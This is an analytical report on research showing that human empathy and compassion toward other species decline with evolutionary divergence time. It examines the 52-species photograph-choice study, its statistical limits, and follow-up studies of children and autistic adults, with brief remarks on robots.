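# Human empathy toward animals and evolutionary distance, and what it implies for robots

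## Evolutionary distance, empathy and attributed sentience defined

On average, people feel more empathy for a species the more recently it shared an ancestor with humans. Researchers have studied this pattern largely by asking people to choose between species. *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time* (Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre, 2019) describes an online survey covering 52 species. Participants saw two unlabelled photographs side by side, such as an orangutan and a scallop. Some completed the sentence "I feel like I'm better able to understand the feelings or the emotions of" by clicking on one of the pictures. Others clicked on the one whose life they would spare first if both were in danger of death.

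Most people would click on the orangutan rather than the scallop, but the reason is unclear. The orangutan is a much closer relative, but it also has hands and a face like ours, appears in documentaries, and is more widely believed to feel pain. An orangutan has all of these traits together, whereas a robot shares no ancestor with us but may well have a face. Robots should therefore rank below even the scallop if kinship itself determines how much people care, but they could rank well above it if having a face matters a lot. Human feelings toward orangutans don't establish how much a robot would care about people.

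Charles Darwin gave an early account of sympathy for animals in *The Descent of Man* (1871), in a passage that Miralles and colleagues use as their epigraph. Darwin thought that sympathy began within the tribe, widened to the nation and then to all peoples, and reached animals late, as "one of the latest moral acquisitions". The passage describes when people came to care about animals, but not which animals they care about most. Darwin noted one exception, writing that the peoples he believed lacked this sympathy did feel it for their pets.

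### Common ancestry and divergence time

In this report, the measure of evolutionary distance is divergence time, the time since two species' lineages split. Any two living species are related to some degree. *Understanding Evolutionary Trees* (Gregory, 2008) compares these relationships to those in a family. Cousins share a grandparent, and neither descends from the other. Similarly, humans and chimpanzees both descend from an ancestral population that was neither human nor chimpanzee.

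A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Mammals are a clade, but the animals people call reptiles form one only if birds are included. All the species in a clade can be equally distant from us, just as all of an aunt's children are equally close kin to her nephew, however many she has and however much they differ. Every bird, from hummingbird to ostrich, therefore has the same divergence time from humans.

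Biologists estimate these times by comparing the DNA or proteins of living species and converting the differences into years, usually using fossils to check the rate. Miralles and colleagues took their times from TimeTree, a public database of published estimates whose current edition, *TimeTree 5*, covers 137,306 species. In the table below, the values for cattle, birds and zebrafish come from a study of chicken genes, *Comparative Genomic Analysis Across Multiple Species to Identify Candidate Genes*, and the rest come from the 52-species survey.

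| Living relative | Millions of years since its lineage split from ours |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 6.7 |
| Cattle (a typical mammal) | about 95 |
| Birds | about 319 |
| Zebrafish (a typical fish) | about 432 |
| Lampreys (jawless fish) | 615 |
| Insects | between 615 and 824 |
| Jellyfish and other cnidarians | 824 |
| Plants | 1,496 |

Other sources give somewhat different numbers. *Ancient evolutionary origins of epigenetic regulation associated with posttraumatic stress disorder* uses 7.2 million years for the chimpanzee, 92 million for dogs, horses and cows, and 324.5 million for the chicken. *Enabling data-driven discoveries in evolutionary genetics and genomics*, by one of TimeTree's founders, attributes such disagreements to new genomes, newer dating methods and different interpretations of the fossils. The oldest splits are the least certain. *A molecular timescale of eukaryote evolution*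 dates the split between animals and fungi to 1,513 million years ago, with a range from 1,384 to 1,642 million. These differences and uncertainties matter little when comparing a cow with a beetle, but they would matter to anyone trying to identify the exact evolutionary distance at which human empathy ends.

All mammals also fall within the first seventh of the scale, which ends with plants. Even the platypus, the mammal most distantly related to us, split from our lineage only about 218 million years ago.

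### Relatedness, resemblance and the ladder

People can see how much an animal in a photograph resembles them, but they have to infer how closely related it is, and they can get this wrong. A coelacanth, a deep-sea fish that scientists knew only from fossils until 1938, looks far more like a trout than like a human, but it is more closely related to us. The trout's lineage branched off first, roughly 424 million years ago. According to *Ancient Grandeur of the Vertebrate Neuropeptide Y System Shown by the Coelacanth*, the ancestors of coelacanths and of land vertebrates may have remained a single lineage for a few tens of millions of years after that. Lungfish also look like fish, but they are the closest living relatives of land vertebrates in the analysis reported in *Giant lungfish genome elucidates the conquest of land by vertebrates*.

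Gregory gives two reasons for such mismatches. First, distantly related lineages can evolve to look alike because they live in similar ways, as whales and fishes do. Linnaeus classified whales as fishes in 1735 and did not move them until 1758. Second, lineages change at different speeds. A crocodile is more closely related to a sparrow than to a lizard, but it looks more like the lizard because the bird lineage has changed a great deal since the two split, while the crocodile lineage has changed rather little. Over the whole tree of life, though, resemblance to humans falls roughly as divergence time grows. Miralles and colleagues rely on this pattern when they treat divergence time as an approximate measure of how many outward traits a species shares with us.

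People also commonly rank animals from "lower" to "higher". This ladder goes back at least to Aristotle, and it was not only European. According to *Before Linnaeus and Darwin*, the sixteenth-century Chinese naturalist Li Shizhen arranged animals from insects through fish, reptiles, birds and beasts to humans, an order he described as "from humble to noble". Psychologists kept a version of the ladder for a long time. In 1958, Harry Harlow still expected an animal's success at learning problems to roughly match its position on the "phylogenetic scale". Hodos and Campbell criticized this thinking in a well-known 1969 paper, and Greenberg later defended a modified ladder based on levels of complexity.

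Ranking animals by complexity does not measure how closely related they are. Gregory sees no scientifically defensible basis for ranking living species as higher or lower. Trout and humans have been evolving for the same length of time since their last common ancestor, so trout are not an earlier stage of evolution. Darwin noted in 1837 that it was absurd to call one animal higher than another, but he was still writing about "the lower animals" in 1871.

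The ladder and divergence time mostly agree, which makes it hard to tell which of them explains human feelings. Li's sequence, read backwards from humans, is very nearly the order in which the lineages split from ours. A survey participant who had absorbed the idea that beasts outrank fish and fish outrank insects would give ratings that fall as divergence time increases, even without responding to kinship.

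### Animals at equal distance

Li's order differs from divergence time in one place. Li ranked birds above reptiles, but birds, crocodiles, turtles and lizards are all equally distant from us, at about 319 million years. The same is true of a much larger and more distant group, the protostomes, which includes spiders, cuttlefish and earthworms. These animals are all equally closely related to humans because their shared lineage separated from ours before they separated from one another.

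If people feel differently about two animals tied at the same distance, distance cannot be the reason. Miralles, Grandgeorge and Raymond (2022), in *Self-perceived empathic abilities of people with autism towards living beings*, gave the photograph test to 202 autistic adults. On the question about understanding feelings, birds were chosen in 65 per cent of their pairings and other reptiles in 57 per cent. Evolutionary distance explains none of that eight-point gap. Among the same participants, the gap between birds and non-human great apes was 21 points, and distance, or something that goes along with it, may well help explain that one.

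The test can show that something besides distance affects people's responses, but not what it is. Birds rank above reptiles on the ladder, but they may also resemble humans more, if people find a bird's voice and movements easier to read. Even a perfect tie wouldn't show that people respond to distance itself. People can't perceive 319 million years in a photograph, so distance can affect them only through things that tend to accompany it.

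### What people feel and what they believe

"Feeling for" an animal covers several responses that usually travel together and sometimes do not.

Affective empathy means sharing or echoing what another seems to feel. Cognitive empathy means working out, or believing one understands, what another feels. Piazza, Leach and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Animal Minds and Mirroring Their Emotions*, built a questionnaire to separate the two. One affective item reads "Seeing a fish taken out of water makes me gasp for air too", and one cognitive item reads "Rats stuck in glue traps feel terror". Among 301 adults in the United Kingdom, agreement on a seven-point scale averaged 4.2 for the affective items and 6.0 for the cognitive ones. A person can therefore be sure that the rat is terrified without feeling terror. The wording probably explains part of the difference, since it is easier to agree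 that a crocodile skinned alive is in agony than to report pain in one's own hand at the thought of a trapped coyote. Piazza and colleagues also cite clinical research that supports the distinction, in which people with psychopathy read others' states accurately without mirroring them, while autistic people tend to show the opposite pattern.

Believing we understand an animal is also different from understanding it. Another person can tell us we have misread them, but Miralles, Grandgeorge and Raymond observe that an animal rarely corrects us unless it attacks or runs away, so a mistaken reading can last indefinitely.

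Compassion is concern for another's suffering together with a wish to help. In the 52-species survey, the difference between compassion and empathy was clearest for the oak. Participants felt about as little able to understand an oak's emotions as those of other plants, yet they chose to save it far more often than that would predict. The tick's empathy score was about the same as those of other protostomes, but its compassion score was much lower. Since all protostomes are equally distant from us, evolutionary distance can't explain the tick's lower compassion score.

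Attributed sentience is the capacity for pleasure, pain and other feelings that people believe a being has, whether or not they are right. It can be high even when cognitive empathy is very low. For example, someone may be convinced that an octopus feels pain but have no idea what it is feeling when its skin changes colour. Questionnaires tend not to separate the two clearly. When Piazza and colleagues ask whether octopuses experience great pain when their arms are cut, someone who answers "yes" is expressing a belief about what octopuses can feel at least as much as any insight into what a particular octopus is feeling.

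A being has moral standing if it counts morally for its own sake. People can judge this separately from whether it is sentient. A cook may grant that a lobster suffers in the pot yet hold that nobody owes lobsters anything, and someone else may think it wrong to fell an ancient oak, for the oak's own sake, without supposing that it feels anything. To measure judgements of moral standing, Piazza and colleagues asked participants to sort 32 animals into those they had a moral obligation to show concern for and those they did not. The number of animals people included correlated more strongly with cognitive empathy (0.47) than with affective empathy (0.26), contrary to the researchers' prediction. The task does not show whether people felt obliged for the animal's own sake, since a fruit grower might acknowledge an obligation to bees entirely for the sake of the orchard.

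### How researchers measure these responses

Choice tasks like the one with the photographs are quick, and they make it hard for participants to claim equal love for all creatures. But they produce only a ranking. A participant who feels nothing for either a scallop or a fern must still choose one, and a species' score depends on which others are in the set. Miralles and colleagues define empathy as connecting with another at an emotional level, but they ask participants about understanding, so the resulting "empathy score" measures felt cognitive empathy. As they acknowledge, their rescue question mixes feelings with ethics, since people weigh both which death would upset them more and which of the two deserves to live.

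Rating scales let a person score every animal high or every animal low, so they come closer to measuring how much someone feels. But people can give answers that make them look good, and older scales often measured several things at once. The most widely used, the Animal Empathy Scale of 2000, includes a statement about being annoyed by people who kiss their pets in public, and half of its items concern pets, dogs or cats. Even with empathy toward humans, people's ratings of their own cognitive empathy barely correlate with their performance on tests of it.

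*Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* (Ragusa, 2025), a review of this literature, reports that bodily measures, which are harder to fake, often track evolutionary closeness when people watch animals in distress. These measures include pupil size and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The review also cites brain-imaging studies that found stronger responses to suffering mammals than to suffering reptiles or insects, in regions that researchers associate with empathy. However, skin conductance measures arousal, and a spider can make a viewer sweat without evoking pity.

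Donations and petitions have the advantage of requiring people to give up at least a little money or time. Ragusa reports that participants in such experiments often give more to charismatic mammals, but can shift their giving once experimenters explain what a less popular species does for its ecosystem. A gift made for that reason may involve no empathy with the animal.

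## The 52-species study of empathy and compassion

Before 2019, researchers had compared people's empathy for various mammals and, less often, for other vertebrates. Miralles and colleagues wanted to know how far the decline in empathy continues beyond the vertebrates, and whether it is gradual or happens in steps, so they needed species from across the tree of life.

### Species, pairs and participants

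They chose 47 animals (including humans), four plants and one mushroom. The 51 non-human species belong to 24 clades, each of which split from the human lineage at a different time. The plants split first and the chimpanzee most recently. Eleven clades, most of them close to us, have only one species in the set. The larger clades have several, all separated from one another by at least 45 million years. The protostomes have eight: a snail, a cuttlefish, a scallop, an earthworm, a beetle, a shrimp, a spider and a tick.

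Miralles and colleagues left out domestic animals because selective breeding may have favoured traits that attract empathy. They also left out young animals because juvenile features are known to increase empathy for mammals. Where they could, they replaced famous species with less famous relatives, such as the bottlenose dolphin with a beluga, but the set still includes a gorilla, a koala and a great white shark. They used four photographs of each species, each showing a different adult, for a total of 208. The human photographs showed two women and two men of different ethnic appearance.

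The website randomly assigned each participant either the empathy question (which species they felt better able to understand) or the compassion question (which one they would save first). The original questionnaire was in French.

Each person judged 22 pairs of pictures. No species appeared in more than one of these pairs, so each person saw 44 of the 52. The software always drew the two pictures from different clades, so no one had to choose between two animals at the same evolutionary distance from humans, such as a spider and a scallop. At the end, the software repeated three of the pairs to check reliability.

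In November and December 2018, 3,509 people took part. Miralles and colleagues kept only adults of European nationality who gave complete information and changed their answer on no more than one of the repeated pairs. This left 2,347 people, of whom 1,134 answered the empathy question and 1,213 answered the compassion question.

### The scores and where they stop falling

A species' score is the number of times participants chose it divided by the number of times they saw it. Empathy scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.91. The orangutan scored highest and rockweed, a seaweed, scored lowest, according to Miralles, Grandgeorge and Raymond, who reused these data as a comparison group for their study of autistic adults. Gorillas scored 0.89, humans 0.87 and chimpanzees 0.86. Compassion scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.79, and the tick scored lowest.

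Empathy and compassion scores had a correlation of 0.868 across the 52 species, so they shared about three-quarters of their variation. Different people answered the two questions, so the correlation can't come from participants trying to be consistent, but it also doesn't show that the people who feel they understand a koala are the ones who would save it. Compassion fell less steeply with evolutionary distance than empathy did, and a few species, such as the tick, the oak and the white shark, had compassion scores far from what their empathy scores would predict.

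Miralles and colleagues first fitted a curve to the empathy scores, and it falls most steeply close to humans. Its coefficients imply a rate of decline of about 12 percentage points per 100 million years there, 9 points at a distance of 300 million years, and fewer than 6 at 600 million.

Miralles and colleagues then fitted two straight lines joined at a bend, and estimated the position of the bend from the data. The bend for empathy was at 611 million years (95 per cent confidence interval 518 to 703 million), and the bend for compassion was at 565 million (413 to 797 million). Beyond these points the scores no longer fell. The researchers list the earlier bend for compassion as one of the differences between the two responses, but the compassion interval contains the whole of the empathy interval, so the two bends could easily be in the same place.

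The first animals beyond the empathy bend are lampreys, whose lineage split from ours 615 million years ago. Taken literally, the estimate means that empathy declines across the jawed vertebrates and reaches its minimum by the most distant of them. Miralles and colleagues advise caution and suggest that the true boundary may be further out, at 824 million years. Most animals closer than that have a head, a front and back, and matching left and right sides. Jellyfish, fungi and plants lack these features, so a viewer has almost nothing to match to a human body.

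A few nearer animals have lost that layout, and they scored as low as jellyfish and plants. They include scallops, sea urchins and tunicates, which are bag-shaped sea animals more closely related to us than any insect. Their low scores may have pulled the estimated bend closer to humans. If so, the flattening depends more on body shape than on a particular divergence date.

### Response times and differences between people

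Participants answered faster when the two species differed more in their evolutionary distance from humans. Response time fell by about 0.17 seconds for each additional 100 million years of difference, so a choice between a chimpanzee and a rosebush took roughly 2.5 seconds less than a choice between two species at nearly equal distances.

Miralles and colleagues are inconsistent about which question took participants longer to answer. Their results give 7.96 seconds for empathy and 6.54 for compassion, for pairs with no difference in evolutionary distance. In their discussion, however, they say participants answered the compassion question more slowly, and they interpret this as hesitation. The labels in the results are probably swapped, because Miralles, Grandgeorge and Raymond later give 6.61 seconds for the same empathy participants. Slower answers on compassion would also fit what several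 participants told the researchers, which was that some of the choices made them uncomfortable because saving one animal meant letting the other die.

People also differed in how strongly they favoured closer relatives. Age, knowledge of biodiversity, opinions on hunting and fishing, and views on the worth of animal life compared with human life mattered for both questions. Sex mattered only for empathy, while diet and the number of kinds of pet a person owned mattered only for compassion. People often choose a diet partly on ethical grounds, so it makes sense that diet would affect whom they would save more than whom they feel they understand. Despite these differences, Miralles and colleagues found that empathy scores remained strongly tied to divergence time.

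### How strong the preference is

To measure the effect of distance on single choices, Miralles and colleagues used logistic regression. This method works with the odds of a choice, meaning the probability that participants choose a species divided by the probability that they don't. The logarithm of the odds is called the logit. A logit of 0 is a coin toss, and a logit of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 73 per cent. If *d* is how much closer one species is to humans than the other, and *b* is the strength of the effect, then

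probability of choosing the closer species = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* × *d*))

The paper gives *b* as 2.54 for empathy and 0.63 for compassion, "for each relative reduction of phylogenetic distance of one million year". This unit can't be right. If it were, a species one million years closer to us than another would win 93 per cent of empathy choices between the two. Chimpanzees are several million years closer to us than orangutans, so they would have been chosen over orangutans almost every time, but orangutans had the higher empathy score.

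A unit of a thousand million years fits far better, though this is inferred from the scores and not stated in the paper. The highest and lowest empathy scores, 0.91 and 0.12, differ by 4.3 logits. The species that received them differ by nearly 1,500 million years in their distance from humans, which gives about 2.9 logits per thousand million years, close to the published 2.54.

The human lineage split from the squirrel's about 90 million years ago and from the barracuda's about 430 million years ago, a difference of 340 million years, or 0.34 of a unit. For empathy, 2.54 × 0.34 = 0.86, so the formula gives a 70 per cent probability that a participant chooses the squirrel. For compassion, 0.63 × 0.34 = 0.21, which gives 55 per cent. The table applies the same calculation to other pairs.

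| Closer species | More distant species | Closer one chosen, empathy | Closer one chosen, compassion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee (6.7 million years) | Squirrel (90 million) | 55% | 51% |
| Squirrel (90 million) | Barracuda (430 million) | 70% | 55% |
| Squirrel (90 million) | Jellyfish (824 million) | 87% | 61% |
| Chimpanzee (6.7 million) | Rosebush (1,496 million) | 98% | 72% |

These percentages probably understate the preference for mammals over fish. The formula spreads the effect of distance evenly over the range, but the actual scores fall fastest among the species closest to humans. On the fitted curves, the empathy score drops by 31 points and the compassion score by 20 between 90 and 430 million years, whereas the coefficients alone predict drops of about 20 and 5.

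The model lets each personal trait change the effect of distance, so the main distance coefficients also seem to apply only to someone in the baseline category of every trait. Judging by the categories missing from Miralles and colleagues' chart of these effects, that person is a woman who eats meat, knows little about biodiversity, has no view on hunting and considers animal life as valuable as human life. Her compassion might well depend less on evolutionary distance than most people's.

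*Influence of phylogenetic proximity on children's empathy towards other species* (Dollion, Miralles and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to treat the unit as uncertain. It repeats the "one million years" wording with a coefficient of 1.17, but its highest and lowest scores imply more than 5 logits per thousand million years, so that larger unit fits the children's results poorly. The researchers may have rescaled the distances differently in each study. The direction of the effect isn't in doubt, but comparing the raw coefficients from the two studies could be misleading.

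### A smooth slope or a series of steps

Miralles and colleagues found no sudden drop in empathy at the sharp moral lines people often draw between living things. Many religious and humanist traditions separate humans from all other species, vegetarians who eat fish separate fish from land vertebrates, vegans separate animals from plants, and many animal welfare laws protect vertebrates but not other animals. The researchers conclude that participants responded to how many features each species shares with humans, which is a matter of degree, and not to ethical categories.

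There is good evidence that the line between animals and plants mattered little to participants. Empathy scores leveled off well before evolutionary distance from humans reached that of plants, and jellyfish scored about as low as plants. If participants had cared much about whether something was an animal, they should have chosen jellyfish over rosebushes often enough to give jellyfish clearly higher scores.

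The evidence for a line at the vertebrates is less clear. Scores decline gradually up to the estimated bend, which lies almost exactly where the jawed vertebrates end, then level off at a roughly constant low value without a sudden drop. Someone who distinguished carefully among vertebrates but lumped all other life together would produce much the same pattern.

Humans scored 0.87, slightly below orangutans, so the scores show no jump for our own species. If every participant had consistently chosen humans over other species, the human score would have been close to 1. Miralles, Grandgeorge and Raymond found this puzzling. They calculated that removing 12 participants who had preferred another species to the human would make the difference between humans and orangutans statistically insignificant, but that they would have to remove at least 49 before humans scored significantly higher than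 chimpanzees. They also wondered whether something about the four human photographs had lowered the score.

Participants chose the human over another primate 69.4 per cent of the time, and over mammals in general 76.2 per cent of the time. Both figures are higher than the coefficient of 2.54 predicts, which is less than 64 per cent even against the platypus, the most distant mammal. Humans may therefore have a modest advantage that distance doesn't account for. Alternatively, the slope may be very steep at short evolutionary distances, for apes and monkeys as well as for humans. Knowing how often participants chose chimpanzees over other primates would help to decide between these explanations, but neither paper reports it.

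Another reason for caution about the smooth slope is that Miralles and colleagues fitted only a curve and a bent line, neither of which can contain a sudden drop. They didn't test whether a model with steps described the scores better.

Averages can also hide steps. Suppose a third of participants feel they understand only mammals, a third all vertebrates, and a third all animals. Each person has a single sharp boundary, but the average scores would fall in three smaller steps. If people drew their lines in many different places, the average would look like a slope. Each participant made only 22 choices, too few to trace the shape of any one person's empathy. The study shows that Europeans as a group don't share a boundary around humans or around animals, but individuals may still have boundaries of their own.

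### What the design can and cannot measure

The choice task only ranks species, so the scores average about a half no matter how much people care. If everyone's empathy for every species doubled, the scores would stay the same.

A species' empathy score can depend on which other species it is compared with. In the 2022 study, autistic adults gave humans a score of 0.53 when the set included all 52 species. Dollion and colleagues recalculated the score from the same people's choices, using only pairs in which both species were among 35 vertebrates and tunicates, and it fell to 0.42. The score fell because the recalculation left out pairs with insects, jellyfish and plants, in which participants had chosen humans more often.

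Dollion and colleagues, who used the same empathy question, acknowledge that it measures only how well people feel they understand a species. The participants in the 52-species study were also all Europeans who had volunteered for an online survey about how people perceive other forms of life. Miralles and colleagues say that researchers need to study non-Western groups, such as hunter-gatherers and herders, before applying the result to humanity as a whole.

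The largest difficulty is that brain size, humanlike features and familiarity all tend to change along with divergence time, as the orangutan and the scallop illustrate. Ragusa points out, for instance, that children hear more stories about mammals than about other animals. Miralles and colleagues did not measure any of these traits or ask how humanlike each species looked. Their explanation relies on humanlike cues, but their data would look the same if participants had been responding to brain size or to how often they had seen each animal on television.

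The same difficulty appears throughout the wider literature. Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal (2015), reviewing research on how people attribute human traits to animals, cite a finding that governments give more conservation money and attention to species that are closely related to humans or look like them. The finding does not separate relatedness from appearance.

Adding more species would not necessarily solve the problem. Apes inherited their similar faces and hands from a common ancestor, so five ape species provide far fewer than five independent tests of the effect of evolutionary distance. Distant relatives of humans that have a humanlike trait, such as the large-eyed cuttlefish, would be more informative, as would close relatives that lack one, such as tunicates. The tunicates' low scores suggest that close kinship matters little when an animal has no visible face or limbs.

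### Koalas against humans

Making people choose between two beings can change the result. Daryl Cameron, a psychologist at Pennsylvania State University, and colleagues tested this with photographs of humans and koalas. According to the John Templeton Foundation, they picked koalas because the animals are not domesticated and participants were unlikely to think of them as food.

Penn State's *Are people more willing to empathize with animals or with other humans?* describes the first experiment, in which 193 people chose repeatedly between a photograph of a college-aged adult and one of a koala. They then had to try to feel what the individual in the picture was feeling on some trials, and only describe its outward appearance on others. Faunalytics' *Empathy For Animals Does Not Have To Be Zero-Sum* reports that participants chose the koala on 33 per cent of the feeling trials and 28 per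 cent of the describing trials, and rated both tasks as more mentally demanding with koalas.

In the second experiment, new participants saw photographs of 18 humans and 18 koalas, one at a time, and chose whether to share each subject's feelings or describe its appearance. They chose to share feelings about 50 per cent of the time for koalas but only about 42 per cent of the time for humans. When people had to choose between a human and a koala in the earlier experiment, they strongly preferred to empathize with the human, but they tended to avoid empathizing with humans when they could describe them instead. Telling half of the participants that they would later be asked how much money they would give to help made no significant difference.

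This reversal doesn't prove that people feel more for koalas than for humans. The second experiment measured how attractive empathy was compared with description, and humans may be easy to describe. In the first experiment, people preferred humans even more strongly for the describing task than for the feeling task, so that preference may have had less to do with empathy than with which pictures were easier to work with.

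Koalas may also be a favourable case. *The Effects of Stereotypes About Animals' Competence and Warmth on Empathy Choice* reports two later experiments that gave participants a similar choice for 48 animals from 16 species. Participants chose empathy less often than detachment for every group of animals. They chose empathy more often for animals they saw as competent and, in one experiment, for those they saw as warm.

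In the 52-species study, the lesson applies most directly to the human score. Only 872 of the roughly 25,000 empathy choices involved a human, so competition between humans and animals can't have produced the whole decline. But every choice required people to pick one species over another, and nobody knows whether a squirrel's advantage over a barracuda would be as large if people judged each animal separately.

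### Earlier comparisons among vertebrates

Some earlier studies had people judge animals one at a time. Westbury and Neumann (2008) showed participants short films of humans and other animals in distress and recorded their ratings, skin conductance and muscle activity. Participants responded more strongly to animals that were more closely related to humans. A later study, *Empathy-Related Ratings to Still Images of Human and Nonhuman Animal Groups* (2015), used photographs instead, because the films had varied in image quality and in what else was happening on screen. The photographs showed humans, primates, four-legged mammals, birds and reptiles in bad situations.

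The animals in these films and photographs were visibly suffering, so there was something to empathize with. But the five groups cover very little of the tree of life. Birds and reptiles are equally distant from us, so the comparison included only a few different distances, all within the nearest quarter of the range that Miralles and colleagues later covered. Empathy scores fall steeply and almost in a straight line over that stretch, so a researcher with only those groups could reasonably have expected the decline to continue through fish, insects and plants, and could not have seen that it levels off.

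## Whether the decline is inborn or learned: children, autistic adults and other cultures

The adults in the 52-species study had spent decades learning which animals people consider clever, lovable or lowly, so their scores can't show whether the decline comes from how people perceive other bodies or from what they have learned about animals. Children have had less time to learn, autistic adults often find other people hard to read, and people outside Europe may have learned different things.

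If people simply respond to how much an animal resembles a human, the decline should start early in life, vary little with experience and appear in every society, because the animal's features are the same whoever is looking at it. If people learn the decline from stories, lessons and meals, it should be weak in young children, grow with age and differ between societies.

Perception can also change with practice, which blurs this contrast. Dollion and colleagues cite research in which infants became worse at telling individual monkeys apart during their first year, as they specialised in human faces. Children might likewise become better at reading humanlike cues, and worse at reading others, just by growing up among people. The decline would then steepen with age in every society, even if nobody taught children that apes matter more than fish.

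### French schoolchildren

Dollion and colleagues gave the photograph test to 308 children in three regions of France, using 35 of the original species. The children showed the decline too, with scores falling roughly linearly by about 7 percentage points per 100 million years of evolutionary distance. Humans scored highest, at 0.76, and the lowest score was 0.08. The effect of distance was stronger in older children.

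The slope did not differ detectably between the 205 children who lived with animals and those who did not. This is only weak evidence against learning from experience. The researchers recorded which animals were in the home at the time, and these were mostly cats and dogs, which probably teach a child little about distantly related animals such as barracudas. They also didn't measure exposure to animals in books or films.

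The paper gives the children's ages as 5 to 12 in the abstract, 8 to 12 in the introduction and 6 to 12 in part of the discussion. The methods section is the most precise, with a range of 5.5 to 12.1 years. The average was 8.7 and the standard deviation 1.5, so most of the children were between about 7 and 10. We can therefore learn little about preschool children from the results. By the age of eight, a child has had years of picture books about bears and rabbits, so finding the decline at that age doesn't show that it is inborn.

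The children's distance coefficient of 1.17 can't be compared directly with the adults' 2.54, because the adults also judged insects, jellyfish and plants. The children saw only chordates, the group that includes vertebrates and their nearest relatives. The most distant species they saw were two tunicates, whose lineage split from ours 676 million years ago. That is only slightly beyond the point where adult scores level off, so we can't tell from these results whether children's empathy levels off too.

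For a fairer comparison, Dollion and colleagues kept only the 10,865 pairs from the adults' answers in which both species were among the children's 35. Distance still affected adults more than children. The difference in slope between the two groups was largest for pairs that included a non-human primate (1.76 logits), smaller for pairs with a human (1.21) or another mammal (1.15), and smallest for pairs of other chordates (0.56). Growing up seems to change people's responses to our closest relatives more than their responses to fish and reptiles.

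The children's procedure also differed from the adults'. The experimenters explained the task to the children with clips of three dogs reuniting with their owners, and the practice pairs contained only mammals. This may have encouraged the children to favour mammals, which would strengthen the decline. The question they were asked also named both species, whereas the adults saw only photographs.

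Careless answers, by contrast, could have made the children's decline look shallower. The researchers used the same reliability check as in the adult study, but a child who answered entirely at random would pass it half the time. The lowest score was 0.08, so probably no more than about 16 per cent of all answers were random. If a fifth had been, no species could have scored much below 0.10. A random share of 16 per cent would turn an 80 per cent preference into a 75 per cent one, which might explain part of the gap between children and adults. However, the youngest children could have been less reliable than average, which would exaggerate the effect of age.

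If the effect of age is real, resemblance alone can't explain it, because children's resemblance to apes doesn't increase with age. Dollion and colleagues suggest that children read humans and similar animals more successfully, or that they specialise in human signals at the expense of others. Lessons about "higher" and "lower" animals would produce the same trend. Children who reported more empathy toward other children did not show a steeper decline, which counts slightly against specialisation. But the questionnaire measured children's reported tendencies rather than how well they read others.

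### Autistic adults

Studying autistic people is another way to examine the role of practice with humans, since many of them find other humans hard to read. Miralles, Grandgeorge and Raymond recruited 202 autistic adults, largely through French autism centres and associations, and compared them with the participants who had answered the empathy question in the 52-species study.

The two groups ranked the other species in almost the same way. Their average scores for each of the 24 non-human clades had a correlation of 0.99. The decline was somewhat shallower among autistic participants, with a coefficient of 1.59 against 2.54 for the same 52 species. The tick scored lowest, at 0.14.

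Humans were the exception. They came 22nd out of 52, close to amphibians and non-avian reptiles:

| Group | Score from autistic adults |
|---|---|
| Non-human great apes | 0.86 |
| Most other mammals | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.65 |
| Reptiles other than birds | 0.57 |
| Humans | 0.53 |
| Amphibians | 0.51 |

The great ape average conflicts with the paper's highest reported score for any species, 0.84 for the fox. Either way, humans scored far below most other mammals. When a human appeared beside another mammal, autistic participants chose the human less than 30 per cent of the time, compared with more than 75 per cent in the other group.

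The low score for humans came from a question about understanding. The researchers did not ask this group which species they would save, so the score doesn't show that autistic people care less about humans. It also doesn't show that they understand people badly. Miralles, Grandgeorge and Raymond point out that people cry with joy, laugh when they are nervous and hide what they feel. Autistic adults may have learned from experience that they can misread people, and so feel less sure of their readings. They have little reason to doubt their reading of a fox. The researchers also mention that some autistic people find eye contact unpleasant, which could put them off photographs of humans.

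The participants reported their own diagnoses, and about two-thirds named Asperger's syndrome, so the results may not apply to all autistic people. Even so, they challenge the idea that resemblance to humans is enough to produce a feeling of understanding, because nothing resembles a human more than another human. They also show that an observer can rank animals by closeness to humans without finding humans the easiest to understand, which also matters when the observer is a robot.

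Autistic adults differed most from the comparison group on pairs involving humans, and generally less for more distant species. Children and adults also differed mainly on our close relatives. When Dollion and colleagues compared the children with the autistic adults, they found no significant difference in slope except for humans. They suggest that most people become experts at reading humans as they grow up, and that this expertise carries over to animals that resemble us. In autistic people, it might develop differently, making the decline shallower.

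This explanation fits both sets of results, but it needs more support. The autistic adults contributed only 1,889 pairs to the comparison with children, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. They also grew up in French-speaking Europe, where they would have had the same picture books and school lessons as everyone else, so their agreement with other adults about the order of the animals could be learned.

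### Saving humans and saving animals

Researchers have also studied how children value animals' lives, as distinct from how well children feel they understand animals. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked 207 American children aged 5 to 9 and 222 adults which of two sinking boats to save. The boats carried different numbers of humans, dogs or pigs. Almost all the adults saved one human over even 100 dogs or pigs, whereas 71 per cent of the children saved 100 dogs over one human. Most children also chose ten pigs over one human.

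In a second experiment, the researchers asked which boat would be saved by "Mr. X", a man who always does the right thing. Children again favoured humans less than adults did, so the result seems to reflect their moral judgement and not just a fondness for dogs.

Being human seems to matter less to children than to adults, even apart from any difference in how much they value intelligence. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Becoming Speciesist* with a story in which magical snow had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so. They told participants that all of them could feel pain and emotion equally. American and Spanish children favoured the human less often than adults did, whatever the mental abilities of the two, though in the American sample the difference was not significant when a clever monkey was matched against a less clever person.

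These experiments mostly show a difference between children and adults, not a steady change during childhood. Wilks and colleagues found no correlation between a child's age and the tendency to put humans first, and they suggest that adolescents learn the idea that humans are morally special. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they also proposed that many young children know little about meat production or animal experiments, and may form strong beliefs about human priority once they find out. In their review *How Do Children Value Animals?*, Neldner and Wilks likewise conclude that the moral standing children grant animals starts high and falls from late childhood onward. A 2026 review by McGuire, Piazza and colleagues, *The development of humans' moral views of other animals*, connects adults' human-centred judgements with the use of animals as a resource.

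Dogs, pigs and monkeys are all mammals, so these studies provide much evidence about the line between humans and animals but little about the decline in empathy from mammals to insects. *How Children and Adults Value Different Animal Lives* (2021) describes an experiment that covers more of this range. In it, 241 English children aged 6 to 10 and 152 adults decided the order in which 19 sick animals, including a human, should get medicine. Every age group put mammals near the top and most invertebrates near the bottom. Children aged 6 to 8 put the dog first, while older children and adults put the human first.

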